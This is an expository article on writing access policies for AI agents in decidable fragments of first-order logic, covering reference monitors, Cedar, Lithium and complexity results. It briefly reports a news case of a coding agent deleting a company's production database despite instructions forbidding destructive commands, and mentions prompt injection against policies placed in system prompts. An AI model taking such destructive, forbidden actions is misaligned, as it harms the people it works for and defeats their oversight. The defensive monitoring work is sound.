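# Access policies for AI agents in fast-checkable fragments of first-order logic

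## Agent permissions and the questions a policy must answer

An access policy for an AI agent is a set of rules that state when the agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. First-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations, can give these rules an exact meaning, but no program can answer every question about rules written in the full logic. Designers of policy languages therefore use fragments, which are parts of the logic that restrict the formulas an author may write. Lithium, for instance, limits how rules may combine, while Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services, allows only conditions that a solver can check. Such restrictions make more questions answerable, or answerable faster, but they prevent authors from writing some of the rules they want.

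### Tool calls and the component that checks them

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, define an AI agent as a large language model together with tools, which are functions that gather information (reading an email) or have side effects (making a bank transfer). A control program called the harness connects the model to the tools. It gives the model the user's task and the history so far, and the model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as delete_file with the path /build/cache/a.tmp. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models.

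Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026 its main software libraries had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client sends the message tools/list to an MCP server, a program that offers tools, and gets back each tool's name, description and input schema, which fixes the expected arguments and their types. To use a tool, the client sends tools/call with the tool's name and arguments. The specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls. If a tool deletes files, its schema only establishes that the file path is a string, so someone must also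 write a rule that decides whether this agent may delete the file at that path.

The July 2026 version also copies the tool's name into a header of the web request, so that a gateway (a program through which the traffic passes) can authorize calls without reading the message body. The name is enough to enforce a rule such as "this agent may not call delete_file at all". A rule about protected files also requires the file path, which is only in the body unless the server has marked it for copying too.

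The easiest place to put a rule is in the model's own instructions. *NOMOS* (2026) describes agents for payments and bookings whose system prompt contains the policy, so compliance depends on the model's reasoning. An attacker can defeat this by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. An agent can also violate its instructions without an attacker. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the whole production database of the software company PocketOS, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. According to the chief executive, the agent had encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to resolve it.

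AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concludes that developers should treat the model as untrusted and put the access decision between the model's output and the tool. Checks inside each tool would be more reliable than instructions to the model, but they end up scattered over many services and are hard to audit. Security engineers call the alternative a reference monitor, a component that compares each action with a policy before the action happens. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a common way to install one, a hook in the agent framework that runs before every tool call and holds the call until the decision arrives. In *Agentao* (2026), the system can ask a person instead of allowing or denying the call itself.

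*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor with five Qwen models, the largest of 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids without the monitor and none with it. The zero is expected, since a monitor blocks exactly what its own policy denies. The loss of task success is more informative, and it depends heavily on the policy. On τ²-bench, success fell only from 72.7% to 70.9% when the monitor explained its denials. On a second benchmark, of prompt-injection attacks, a read-only policy cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

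The protection also requires that the facts reaching the monitor match the real state of the system and that every consequential call pass through the monitor. A developer can accidentally break the second requirement by putting the monitor inside their application. Anthropic's servers run some tools, such as web search and code execution, and the application usually sees these calls only after they have finished, too late for the monitor to block them.

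Speed also matters, because the agent waits for each decision. *NOMOS* reports a trial in which the checker was a language model that read the whole dialogue before each call that would change something. Simulations took 74% longer on average with this checker. A fixed program needs microseconds per decision.

### A policy as a formula

A fixed program needs an unambiguous rule to decide whether to permit an action, and English rules are often ambiguous. Halpern and Weissman's *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, the paper that introduced Lithium, gives the example "only librarians may edit the on-line catalog". This could mean that librarians may edit the catalog and others may not, or only that others may not, leaving open whether librarians may. An author who writes the rule in logic must choose between these meanings.

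In first-order logic, a constant names one object, as builder might name a particular agent, and a variable such as a or f stands for any object. A predicate expresses a property or a relation. Protected(f) means that f is a protected file, and Appoints(a, b) means that agent a has appointed b as its sub-agent. A function term names an object using other objects, as delete(f) names the action of deleting f. Because delete(f) is a name, it is neither true nor false, and it can appear in a statement only inside a predicate, as in Permitted(builder, delete(f)). A literal is a statement made of a single predicate and its arguments, such as Protected(f), or the negation of one, such as ¬Protected(f). The signs ∧, ∨ and ⇒ mean "and", "or" and "if … then", and the quantifiers ∀x and ∃x mean "for every x" and "for some x".

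Halpern and Weissman define a policy as a formula of the shape

∀x₁ … ∀xₘ (C ⇒ Permitted(t, t′))

or the same with ¬Permitted at the end. Here C is any condition, t names the principal (the person, agent or program on whose authority the request comes) and t′ names the action. Everything else that bears on the decision goes into the environment, which holds particular facts, such as "this file is protected", and general statements, such as "every cache file is temporary". The predicate Permitted may not occur in the environment. This keeps the description of the world apart from the rules that govern it.

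Take a company whose agents maintain a software project under five rules.

- R1. An agent may delete temporary files: ∀a∀f (Agent(a) ∧ Temporary(f) ⇒ Permitted(a, delete(f))).
- R2. No agent may delete a protected file: ∀a∀f (Agent(a) ∧ Protected(f) ⇒ ¬Permitted(a, delete(f))).
- R3. Build outputs and cache files are temporary: ∀f (BuildOutput(f) ⇒ Temporary(f)) and ∀f (CacheFile(f) ⇒ Temporary(f)).
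- R4. A sub-agent may do whatever the agent that appointed it may do: ∀a∀b∀x (Permitted(a, x) ∧ Appoints(a, b) ⇒ Permitted(b, x)).
- R5. An agent may delete a database only if a person approved that deletion within the past hour, and at most three times a day.

R3 does not mention Permitted, so by Halpern and Weissman's definition it belongs to the environment. R4 has Permitted in both its condition and its conclusion, so one permission can produce another for a sub-agent, and then another for that sub-agent's own sub-agents. R5 has no formula yet because its condition depends on when an approval came and how many deletions have already happened that day. It is also ambiguous in the same way as the librarians example, since "only if" rules out deletion without approval but leaves unclear whether approval is enough. Rules of this type are in practical use. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*,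 the documentation of a service that checks agents' tool calls at a gateway, gives as examples an approval that must precede a transfer and a limit on how often an action may run.

### One request, missing facts, all requests

Suppose builder requests the deletion of the file c1, and the records contain every relevant fact, namely that builder is an agent and that c1 is a cache file and not protected. A program substitutes builder for a and c1 for f, then concludes from R3 that c1 is temporary and from R1 that builder may delete it. The program has evaluated one request against complete facts, as a monitor does before each call. The Cedar documentation phrases the question as "Is this request authorized?"

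Often the facts are incomplete. An entailment query asks whether a permission (or a prohibition) follows from the policy and whatever facts there are. In symbols, with E for the environment and p₁ to pₙ for the policies, it asks whether

E ∧ p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ ⇒ Permitted(t, t′)

is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of the symbols. Let c2 be a file from a build system that writes nothing but build outputs and cache files, and suppose the records do not show which of the two it is. The environment then contains BuildOutput(c2) ∨ CacheFile(c2). A program that merely looks up facts finds neither "c2 is a build output" nor "c2 is a cache file" and gets no further. Yet the permission follows, since in either case R3 makes c2 temporary and R1 applies. Entailment takes in this sort of reasoning by cases, which is part of what makes it expensive.

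A consistency query checks whether the environment and the policies can all be true together. Suppose c3 is a cache file marked as protected. R1 and R3 permit builder to delete it and R2 forbids it, so the statements contradict each other. In first-order logic, every statement follows from contradictory premises, including both a permission to delete the production database and a prohibition on deleting it. A monitor that approved whatever its premises entail would then approve everything. The answers to entailment queries are therefore useful only after consistency has been established.

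Policy analysis covers all possible requests, usually before a policy takes effect. AWS gives an example from an online shop. A rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor then adds a condition to the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This loosens the rule, although adding a condition looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which was not eligible before, now gets the discount. Tests might miss this because they cover only the orders a tester thought of. Policy analysis checks whether the new policy allows any possible request that the old one did not.

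A class of questions is decidable if some procedure always answers them correctly in finite time. Entailment in full first-order logic is not decidable. Even for a decidable class, the time can be far too long. A procedure that tries every combination of 60 unknown yes-or-no facts faces about 10¹⁸ cases, which would take more than 36 years at a billion cases a second. A class is tractable if the time needed is bounded by a low-degree polynomial in the size of the input. With a quadratic bound, for instance, doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the work. A monitor needs tractable questions because each call waits for its answer, while an analysis that runs when somebody edits a policy can take minutes.

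### Forbidden, unregulated and denied

An action is permitted if the environment and the policies entail Permitted for it, and forbidden if they entail ¬Permitted. If they entail neither, the action is unregulated. Under R1 to R4, reading c1 is unregulated because R1, R2 and R3 do not apply to reading, and R4 only passes on existing permissions.

A monitor still has to allow or stop the call. Most access-control systems deny by default, which means that they refuse whatever no rule permits. UNIX file permissions and Cedar both follow this convention. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar denies a request if any forbidding policy matches it, allows it if only permitting policies match, and denies it if no policy matches. Cedar calls a denial by a forbidding policy explicit and a denial for lack of a permitting policy implicit. This procedure denies the request involving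 the protected cache file c3 because R2 overrides R1. No contradiction arises and the file is safe, but the policy's author gets no sign that the two rules conflict unless a separate analysis checks for it.

Whether a refused action was forbidden or merely unregulated makes no difference for a single call, but Halpern and Weissman argue that it matters when people compare policies. For example, a hospital wants to verify that it permits what the government permits and forbids what the government forbids. The hospital also lets nurses park in Lot A, on which the government has no rule. If the government's policy treats everything unmentioned as forbidden, the parking rule makes the hospital appear noncompliant, and the hospital can pass the check only if its policy is essentially the same as the government's. A company that compares one team's agent policy with a company-wide policy would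 have the same problem.

Deny by default is an instance of the closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false unless it can be shown to be true. This is cautious when applied to Permitted, but applying it to other predicates can allow actions that should be denied. In Halpern and Weissman's example, Alice may apply for a loan if she does not have bad credit, and the system judges her credit from a report that she supplies. If she has bad credit and leaves the report out, the system finds no proof of bad credit and lets her apply. R1 and R2 have the same gap under Cedar's procedure if a missing label counts as false. When the label on a protected cache file fails to load, R1 matches but R2 does not, so the agent may delete the file. Sankar and colleagues close this gap by treating missing or malformed data as an error, distinct from "false", and denying any call for which a relevant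 check ends in an error.

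## Why policies in full first-order logic cannot be checked automatically

Halpern and Weissman's definition lets a policy's condition be any first-order formula, which makes permission queries undecidable in general. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid. A permission query can contain any such formula, so a program that answered every permission query correctly would also decide validity, which they proved impossible.

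### A validity question inside a permission query

Let f be any formula without free variables that does not mention Permitted (f is a formula here, not a file as in R1). Let c be an agent and c′ an action. Suppose the environment is empty and the only policy is f ⇒ Permitted(c, c′). The query whether c may do c′ then asks whether

(f ⇒ Permitted(c, c′)) ⇒ Permitted(c, c′)

is valid. An implication A ⇒ B fails only when A is true and B is false, so it means the same as ¬A ∨ B. With P short for Permitted(c, c′), the query simplifies as follows.

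1. (f ⇒ P) ⇒ P
2. (¬f ∨ P) ⇒ P, by rewriting the inner implication
3. ¬(¬f ∨ P) ∨ P, by rewriting the outer one
4. (f ∧ ¬P) ∨ P, by moving the negation inward
5. (f ∨ P) ∧ (¬P ∨ P), by distributing
6. f ∨ P, because ¬P ∨ P is always true

The last formula is valid exactly when f is valid. If f is true under every interpretation, so is f ∨ P. If some interpretation makes f false, we can change that interpretation so that c lacks the permission, which makes P false. The formula f is still false because it does not mention Permitted, so f ∨ P is false too.

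Gurevich (1990), in *On the Classical Decision Problem*, describes a formula that is valid exactly if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. It states that certain axioms of arithmetic imply the existence of positive numbers x, y and z and an exponent u above 2 with xᵘ + yᵘ = zᵘ. If a policy has this formula as its condition, answering "may builder delete c1?" requires settling Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. A checker for full first-order logic would have to handle this policy, even though nobody would write it.

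First-order validity is undecidable, but a mechanical procedure can list all valid formulas, as Börger, Grädel and Gurevich point out in *The Classical Decision Problem*. A program that searches for a proof will therefore eventually confirm any permission that follows from the policy, but it may run forever if the permission does not follow. A monitor could safely deny the call if the search exceeds a time limit.

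A time limit does not solve the problem for consistency queries. If a second rule unconditionally forbids c′ to c, the two rules contradict each other exactly when f is valid. A search will therefore find a contradiction if there is one, but may never establish that there is none. The permissions a monitor derives are not reliable until the rules have been shown to be consistent.

### Alternating quantifiers and nested functions

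Limiting what f may contain does not always make validity decidable. Any first-order formula can be rewritten with all its quantifiers in front, and an alternation is a place where they change from ∃ to ∀ or the reverse. For example, "some reviewer has checked every file", or ∃r∀x Checked(r, x), has one alternation. Halpern and Weissman prove in their first theorem that validity is undecidable for queries of the form (f ⇒ Permitted(c, c′)) ⇒ Permitted(c, c′), even if f has a single alternation and Permitted is its only non-logical symbol.

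Because f may now mention Permitted, the proof needs an extra step. Since f contains no constants, its truth doesn't depend on what c and c′ denote. So if f ∨ Permitted(c, c′) is valid, f must be true in every interpretation where at least one agent lacks at least one permission. In the remaining interpretations, every agent may do everything, so we can replace each occurrence of Permitted with "true", and the resulting formula is easy to decide. A program that answers permission queries, together with this check, would therefore decide whether f is valid.

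Whether validity is decidable depends on the order of the quantifiers. *Skolemization and Decidability of the Bernays–Schönfinkel Class in Gödel Logics* (Baaz, Gamsakhurdia and Lolic, 2025) cites a 1928 result that validity is decidable for formulas without function symbols in which every ∀ precedes every ∃. The difficult conditions are those that begin with ∃. According to the classification by Börger and colleagues, validity is undecidable for formulas with three ∃ followed by any number of ∀, even with just one two-place predicate. Two ∃ are enough if the formulas may also use equality. The reviewer condition, with one ∃, does not cause undecidability by itself.

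In the environment, the dangerous quantifier order is reversed to ∀∃, because the environment is on the left of the main implication. For example, "Every agent has a supervisor" has the form ∀a∃b. Together with statements that rule out loops, it requires an endless chain of supervisors.

A function can generate an endless chain without any alternation. The second theorem concerns queries of the form

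(∀x₁∀x₂ (f ⇒ Permitted(c, c′))) ⇒ Permitted(c, c′)

in which f has no quantifiers and its only non-logical symbols are Permitted and one function with a single argument. Validity is undecidable for these queries too. Let parent(x) be the folder that contains x. The function applies to its own results, giving parent(parent(x)) and so on, so a short formula can refer to infinitely many objects. Börger and colleagues explain how such a chain can stand in for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. With one variable for the time step and another for the memory cell, a formula can then describe the run of an arbitrary computer program, and whether such a program ever stops is itself undecidable.

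R1 also has two variables and a one-argument function, delete, but it does not cause this problem. Halpern and Weissman give every term a sort, or type. The function delete takes a file and returns an action, so it cannot be applied to its own result. If no function can be applied to its own results, even indirectly through other functions, the constants generate only finitely many terms and universal rules remain decidable. The same reasoning covers Halpern and Weissman's example of an environment statement, "at all times, there is a senior staff member who is on call". Each time requires a person, but that person does not require another time. Sorts do not rule out the problem for rules about nested folders, because a folder and the folder that contains it have the same sort.

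Policies can do without alternation more easily than without quantifiers altogether. If authors could use no quantifiers, each rule would have to name one particular agent and one particular action. Many rules that seem to need ∃ can use ∀ instead. "An agent may deploy if some person has approved it" is naturally

∀a (∃h Approved(h, a) ⇒ Permitted(a, deploy)),

which is equivalent to

∀a∀h (Approved(h, a) ⇒ Permitted(a, deploy)).

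Halpern and Weissman found that they could write all the policies they had collected from libraries and government databases with ∀ alone.

### Decidable but still hard

The third theorem removes both sources of undecidability. It allows no function symbols, and only ∀ in front of environment statements and policies. It also sets a fixed limit on the arity of predicates (the number of arguments they take). Permission queries are then decidable, because a program needs to consider only the objects that the query names. Any interpretation in which all the premises are true and the permission is false remains a counterexample after every unnamed object is removed, because a statement about all objects cannot become false when there are fewer of them. With n constants, a program therefore needs to check only the interpretations with at most n objects (or one object, if there are no constants).

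There may be many of these interpretations. The theorem places the queries in Π₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The first level includes NP, the questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly, and co-NP, the questions whose "no" answers have such proofs. A question in Π₂ᵖ has the form "for every A, is there a B that passes a quick check?" Here A is a way of filling in all the facts and permissions, and B is a choice of objects for the variables. The permission follows from the premises if, for every A in which it is false, there is a B for which A violates a premise. Even with instant answers to all NP questions, a program would still have to establish this for every A.

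Halpern and Weissman also prove that these queries are at least as hard as every problem in Π₂ᵖ, even if each policy's condition is only literals joined by "and". If the environment has no quantifiers, the queries are still at least as hard as every problem in NP and every problem in co-NP. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

Without the limit on arity, the complexity class becomes co-NEXPTIME, and a counterexample can be exponentially long. Over ten objects, a two-place predicate has 100 possible facts and a twenty-place predicate has 10²⁰. Börger and colleagues present a proof that the corresponding satisfiability problem needs exponential time in the worst case, even for a procedure that can guess. The proof relies on no unproved assumption, unlike the usual argument against fast algorithms for NP-hard problems. A company with a fixed set of predicates has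 a fixed maximum arity, so the milder result for limited arity applies to it.

### A search hidden in one rule

Halpern and Weissman prove the NP part by turning a well-known search problem into a policy. A Hamiltonian path is a route through a network that visits every node exactly once, and deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in NP. Suppose a company has four servers, s1 to s4, and lets builder start a backup if a route of direct links runs through four different servers:

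∀x₁∀x₂∀x₃∀x₄ (x₁≠x₂ ∧ x₁≠x₃ ∧ x₁≠x₄ ∧ x₂≠x₃ ∧ x₂≠x₄ ∧ x₃≠x₄ ∧ Link(x₁, x₂) ∧ Link(x₂, x₃) ∧ Link(x₃, x₄) ⇒ Permitted(builder, backup))

The environment lists the links s1–s2, s2–s3, s2–s4 and s3–s4, each in both directions. It must also state that the four names refer to different servers, because in first-order logic two names may refer to the same object.

There are 24 orders for visiting four servers. Server s1 links only to s2, so it must come first or last. The orders s1, s2, s3, s4 and s1, s2, s4, s3 both work, as do their reverses, so the permission follows.

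Without the link s3–s4, none of the 24 orders works, because the two servers in the middle of a route need two links each and only s2 has more than one. The permission therefore no longer follows. A person can see this from a drawing, but a program that simply tries the orders has to reject all 24.

For 20 servers, the rule needs 190 inequalities and 19 links, which fit on a page, but the servers can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. Better algorithms can handle 20 servers quickly, but every known algorithm's worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of servers.

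This example has a single rule and a complete list of links, and it is hard because of the number of variables in the rule. The co-NP part of the theorem comes from missing facts instead. If a condition combines n yes-or-no facts and the environment contains no information about any of them, the permission follows only if the condition is true for all 2ⁿ combinations of their values.

### Worst cases and ordinary policies

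Most rules have few variables. R1 has two, so with 1,000 objects a program has to try at most a million substitutions, compared with 10⁶⁰ for a rule with 20 variables. Börger and colleagues show that a fixed limit on the number of ∀ variables brings the satisfiability problem down to NP, which puts the corresponding permission queries in co-NP. Different rules can reuse the same variables, so limiting the number in each rule is enough, however many rules there are. Reasoning about unknown facts is still hard, but a monitor with complete records doesn't need to do it.

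Undecidability is likewise a property of a whole class of queries, and many individual queries in an undecidable class are easy. Halpern and Weissman write that things are "not nearly as bad as they seem", and the formulas in their proofs look nothing like the library rules they collected. The results matter mainly to the designer of a policy language, who must guarantee an answer for rules that nobody has written yet. If the language allows all of first-order logic, adding one natural statement, such as "every agent has a supervisor", may mean that the checker never finishes on a policy it used to handle in milliseconds.

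The classification by Börger and colleagues gives designers some guidance by listing 16 minimal undecidable classes and 7 maximal decidable ones, defined by the order of the quantifiers and the number and arity of the symbols. But it does not cover how rules combine, and checking formulas in many of the decidable classes is still far too slow for a monitor.

Policy languages therefore add their own restrictions, and three approaches are common. Lithium limits how rules can interact. Datalog allows only if-then rules without function symbols, and a program applies these rules to known facts until nothing new follows. Policy languages that extend Datalog add function symbols and negation only in limited ways. Cedar has no quantifiers and uses an SMT solver to analyze policies. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether formulas over data such as numbers, strings and sets can be satisfied.

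## Lithium: restricting how rules interact

Checking a policy becomes slow when the conclusion of one rule can trigger further rules. Lithium, the fragment that Halpern and Weissman designed for access policies, lets two rules combine into a new conclusion but does not let that conclusion combine with a third rule. This restriction allows policy writers to include explicit prohibitions and use function terms such as delete(f) almost freely. Halpern and Weissman presented the approach at a conference in 2003, named the fragment Lithium in a 2006 revision and published the journal version in 2008.

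A Lithium rule is an if-then statement whose condition is one or more literals joined by "and", and whose conclusion is Permitted or ¬Permitted for some agent and action. In the environment, particular facts are literals without variables, such as CacheFile(c1), and general statements have the same form as rules but with some other literal as the conclusion. R1 to R4 all have the form of a Lithium rule, so whether they belong to Lithium depends on how they interact.

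### Matching literals

Since A ∧ B ⇒ C means the same as ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C, a program can rewrite each rule as a clause, a list of literals with "or" between them. Without their quantifiers, R1 and R2 become

R1: ¬Agent(a) ∨ ¬Temporary(f) ∨ Permitted(a, delete(f))

R2: ¬Agent(a) ∨ ¬Protected(f) ∨ ¬Permitted(a, delete(f))

A literal is bipolar if some substitution for the variables makes it the exact negation of another literal in the policies or general statements. The last literals of R1 and R2 match in this way, so both are bipolar. ¬Agent(a) is not bipolar, because neither clause contains Agent without a negation. Permitted(a, delete(f)) would not match ¬Permitted(a, read(f)), because no substitution turns delete(f) into read(f).

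Particular facts do not count, because they do not join two rules together. Agent(builder) is the negation of ¬Agent(builder), but it only establishes that builder meets one condition of R1.

### Policies whose rules never combine

Halpern and Weissman start from a stricter language than Lithium, with four restrictions:

1. The environment contains only particular facts.
2. The policies contain no bipolar literals.
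3. Neither the environment nor the policies mention equality.
4. Every variable in a rule also occurs in that rule's Permitted literal.

Under the first three restrictions, a permission follows from the whole policy exactly when it follows from the facts and a single rule. Each restriction blocks one way a permission could depend on several statements at once. A general statement such as R3 can make one fact imply another that a rule needs. Bipolar literals let two rules support a conclusion that neither supports alone, and equality lets a fact about one name apply to another.

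The restriction on variables makes a single rule quick to check. Suppose builder asks to delete b1, which the records list as temporary. Matching the request with the conclusion of R1 sets a to builder and f to b1. No variables remain, so the program only has to look up Agent(builder) and Temporary(b1). The restriction rules out the rule that an agent may deploy if some person has approved it. A request to deploy identifies the agent but not the person, so the program would have to check every person in the records.

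Under all four restrictions, a program can answer a permission query in time

O((|E| + |P| · |Permitted(t, t′)|) · log |E|)

where E is the environment, P is the set of policies, the bars stand for length in symbols, and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". The logarithm is the cost of finding a fact in a search tree. The request itself is short, so doubling the number of rules at most roughly doubles the work. Function terms and predicates with many arguments are both allowed, although they caused undecidability or exponential time in the less restricted languages.

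UNIX file permissions meet all four restrictions, since each rule lets a class of users perform one operation on one file. Halpern and Weissman expect most policies that contain only permissions, or only prohibitions, to have no bipolar literals, because lacking a credential such as a library card or a driver's license rarely gives anyone more rights. A credential therefore seldom appears negated in one rule and unnegated in another. This expectation fails when a policy mixes permissions and prohibitions. For example, "A person may smoke if and only if she is over eighteen" becomes two rules in which every literal is bipolar. Similarly, R1 satisfies the restrictions by itself but not together with R2.

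### Resolution

When rules can combine, a program needs a way to find the combined conclusions. Resolution is a standard method for this. From A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C it infers B ∨ C, because B must be true if A is false, and C must be true if A is true. In an example by Halpern and Weissman, one rule lets Alice cry if she is happy and another lets her cry if she is not:

¬Happy(Alice) ∨ Permitted(Alice, cry)

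Happy(Alice) ∨ Permitted(Alice, cry)

Resolving the two rules gives Permitted(Alice, cry), which neither rule implies alone. The widely used policy language XACML would not grant this permission unless the environment established whether Alice is happy.

A program can resolve every matching pair of clauses, add the results to the collection and repeat until nothing new appears. If the query does not mention equality, the permission follows exactly when it follows from the particular facts and a single clause in the final collection. The program can then check clauses one by one again, and the time this takes depends on how many there are.

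Lithium keeps the collection small by allowing at most one bipolar literal per clause. Resolution removes the matched literal from both parent clauses, so the derived clause has no bipolar literals and cannot resolve with anything. Every derivation therefore stops after one step. Each pair of clauses yields at most one new clause, so a hundred rules yield at most 4,950 new clauses.

A single rule with two bipolar literals can make the collection infinite. Suppose Alice may play, and if someone may play, so may their boss. Resolution derives a clause for Alice's boss, a longer one for her boss's boss, and so on without end. This happens even if the records name only three bosses, because resolution works on the rules before it uses the facts. R4, which passes permissions from an agent to its sub-agents, has the same structure, so it is outside Lithium.

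### When a permission meets a prohibition

Suppose a build team wrote R1 and a security team wrote R2. Resolving the two clauses on their Permitted literals gives

¬Agent(a) ∨ ¬Temporary(f) ∨ ¬Protected(f)

The two teams' rules imply that if any agent exists, no file is both temporary and protected, although neither team wrote this. An agent would be both permitted and not permitted to delete such a file, which is a contradiction. In first-order logic, a permission and a prohibition can therefore jointly imply a fact about files.

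A fact of this kind can produce permissions that look unrelated to either rule. Halpern and Weissman describe a university where faculty members may chair committees, students may not chair committees, and anyone who is not a faculty member may take naps. The first two rules imply that no student is a faculty member, so Alice, a student, may nap. A program that ignored prohibitions when checking permissions would miss this permission.

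Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, discuss an almost identical policy and count such reasoning as a drawback. Each rule alone leaves the request undecided, so a reader has to consider all three at once to see why the student gets the permission. They prove that, in Lithium, knowing what each rule decides about a request is not always enough to know what the whole policy decides. An administrator who edits one rule may therefore change the outcome of requests that the rule does not appear to concern. In the language with the four restrictions, knowing what each rule decides is enough to know what the policy decides.

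Halpern and Weissman prove that a program can ignore the prohibitions when answering permission queries if resolving a permission with a prohibition, on a literal containing Permitted, yields only clauses that already follow from the environment or from a single rule. In that case, the prohibitions add no permissions. The theorem covers every set of rules whose conditions do not mention Permitted, and almost all the rules they collected meet this requirement.

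For R1 and R2, the author can meet the condition by confirming the derived fact and adding it to the environment:

∀a∀f (Agent(a) ∧ Temporary(f) ⇒ ¬Protected(f))

R2 then makes no difference to permission queries. In any situation where the environment is true, we can grant only the permissions that R1 requires. R2 would be violated only if some agent had permission to delete a protected file. R1 requires that permission only for temporary files, and the environment now rules out a file that is both protected and temporary. R2 therefore holds in every such situation without any change to the permissions.

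The same argument shows that the rules are consistent if the environment is. In any situation that fits the environment, granting the permissions that R1 requires satisfies both rules. Halpern and Weissman prove this for all policies that meet their condition. To check that the whole policy is consistent, a company therefore only has to check the environment, which is much less work when several teams write rules.

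### Confirming a fact or changing a rule

The company in the running example has a protected cache file, c3. R3 makes c3 temporary, so the derived fact is false. If the author confirmed it anyway, the rules would be consistent with any consistent environment, but the environment would become contradictory once it included the records about c3. Every permission and prohibition would then follow, as before. The consistency theorem is useful only if somebody checks that the confirmed facts are true and will stay true.

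The author should therefore change a rule. Adding an exception to R1 gives

R1′: ∀a∀f (Agent(a) ∧ Temporary(f) ∧ ¬Protected(f) ⇒ Permitted(a, delete(f)))

Resolving R1′ with R2 on Permitted produces a clause that contains both Protected(f) and ¬Protected(f). This clause is always true, so there is nothing to confirm. Builder may delete temporary files that are not protected, and R2 forbids it from deleting c3.

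A program could add the derived facts automatically, but Halpern and Weissman advise against it. In their university example, a student might one day join the faculty. The policy author should then decide whether that person may chair committees, since neither original rule was written with that case in mind. Halpern and Weissman expect that most derived facts will either be ones the author agrees should have been in the environment from the start, or signs that the rules need rewriting.

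The author may have to answer many questions. If no condition mentions Permitted, each permission can produce at most one derived fact with each prohibition, so 20 permissions and 10 prohibitions can produce up to 200 derived facts. In practice there will be fewer, because only rules about the same action can resolve with each other. For example, a permission to delete files does not resolve with a prohibition on sending payments.

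Changing R1 also protects against missing records. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi proved that leaving true facts out of a request in Lithium never gains access that the full facts would have denied. But the theorem does not cover requests whose full facts contradict the policy, such as a request to delete c3 under the original R1 and R2. If the label Protected(c3) fails to load, those rules permit the deletion without contradiction. R1′ avoids this problem because it permits a deletion only if the environment implies that the file is not protected. However, the records must then establish this for every file an agent is allowed to delete.

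### Definitions

R3 says that build outputs and cache files are temporary. As clauses, its two statements are

¬BuildOutput(f) ∨ Temporary(f)

¬CacheFile(f) ∨ Temporary(f)

When R1, R2 and R3 are combined, R1 has two bipolar literals: ¬Temporary(f), which matches both parts of R3, and Permitted(a, delete(f)), which matches R2. A derivation can then take two steps. R3 and R1 imply a permission to delete cache files, and that permission and R2 imply that no cache file is protected. The three together are therefore outside Lithium.

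Halpern and Weissman solve this by replacing a defined term with its definition. R1 becomes two rules, and R3 is no longer necessary for answering questions about deletion:

R1a: ∀a∀f (Agent(a) ∧ BuildOutput(f) ⇒ Permitted(a, delete(f)))

R1b: ∀a∀f (Agent(a) ∧ CacheFile(f) ⇒ Permitted(a, delete(f)))

Each of these clauses has one bipolar literal, the Permitted literal that matches R2, and R2 still has only one. If the records sometimes label a file as temporary directly, the author can keep R1 as well, because without R3, R1's literal ¬Temporary(f) no longer matches anything. Resolving the new rules with R2 also raises more specific questions than before: whether a build output can be protected, and whether a cache file can. A cache file can, because of c3, so at least R1b needs the exception ¬Protected(f).

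The substitution can increase the number of rules considerably. If a rule uses m defined terms, and term i has cᵢ alternative definitions, the rule turns into

c₁ × c₂ × ⋯ × cₘ

rules. In Halpern and Weissman's example, adult members of a video store may send questions to its helpdesk. "Adult" has one definition for New York and one for Alaska, and there are three types of member, so one rule becomes six. In the legislation they examined, a rule typically uses fewer than three defined terms, each with fewer than five definitions. That means at most 16 rules for each original one. Five terms with four definitions each would already require 1,024.

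A program can reduce the number for a request by removing definitions that do not apply to it. When builder asks to delete c1, which the records list only as a cache file, R1b is enough.

For R1 to R3, separating the permissions from the prohibitions would also have worked. Without R2, the only bipolar literal in R1 is ¬Temporary(f). Substitution is needed when a single permission uses two defined terms, as the helpdesk rule does.

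Confirmed facts also count toward the limit. Suppose the environment includes R3 and also states that every file with customer data is protected. The fact that no temporary file is protected then has two bipolar literals, since ¬Temporary(f) matches R3 and ¬Protected(f) matches the new statement. The revised rule R1′ avoids this problem. The only bipolar literal is ¬Temporary(f) in R1′ for the set of permissions, and ¬Protected(f) in R2 for the set of prohibitions. Halpern and Weissman suspect that policy authors can usually find a repair of this kind, but say they have not checked extensively.

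Some statements resist both repairs. "A folder inside a protected folder is protected" gives the clause

¬Protected(parent(x)) ∨ Protected(x)

Each literal matches the other, with parent(x) in place of x, so the statement is outside Lithium even on its own. Replacing Protected with its definition never ends, because the definition itself contains Protected. This is a natural rule to want for an agent that works with files. The program that supplies the facts could instead list all the folders above a file, and a rule could check this list in one step. That moves the repeated reasoning out of the policy and into ordinary code, which a policy checker cannot examine.

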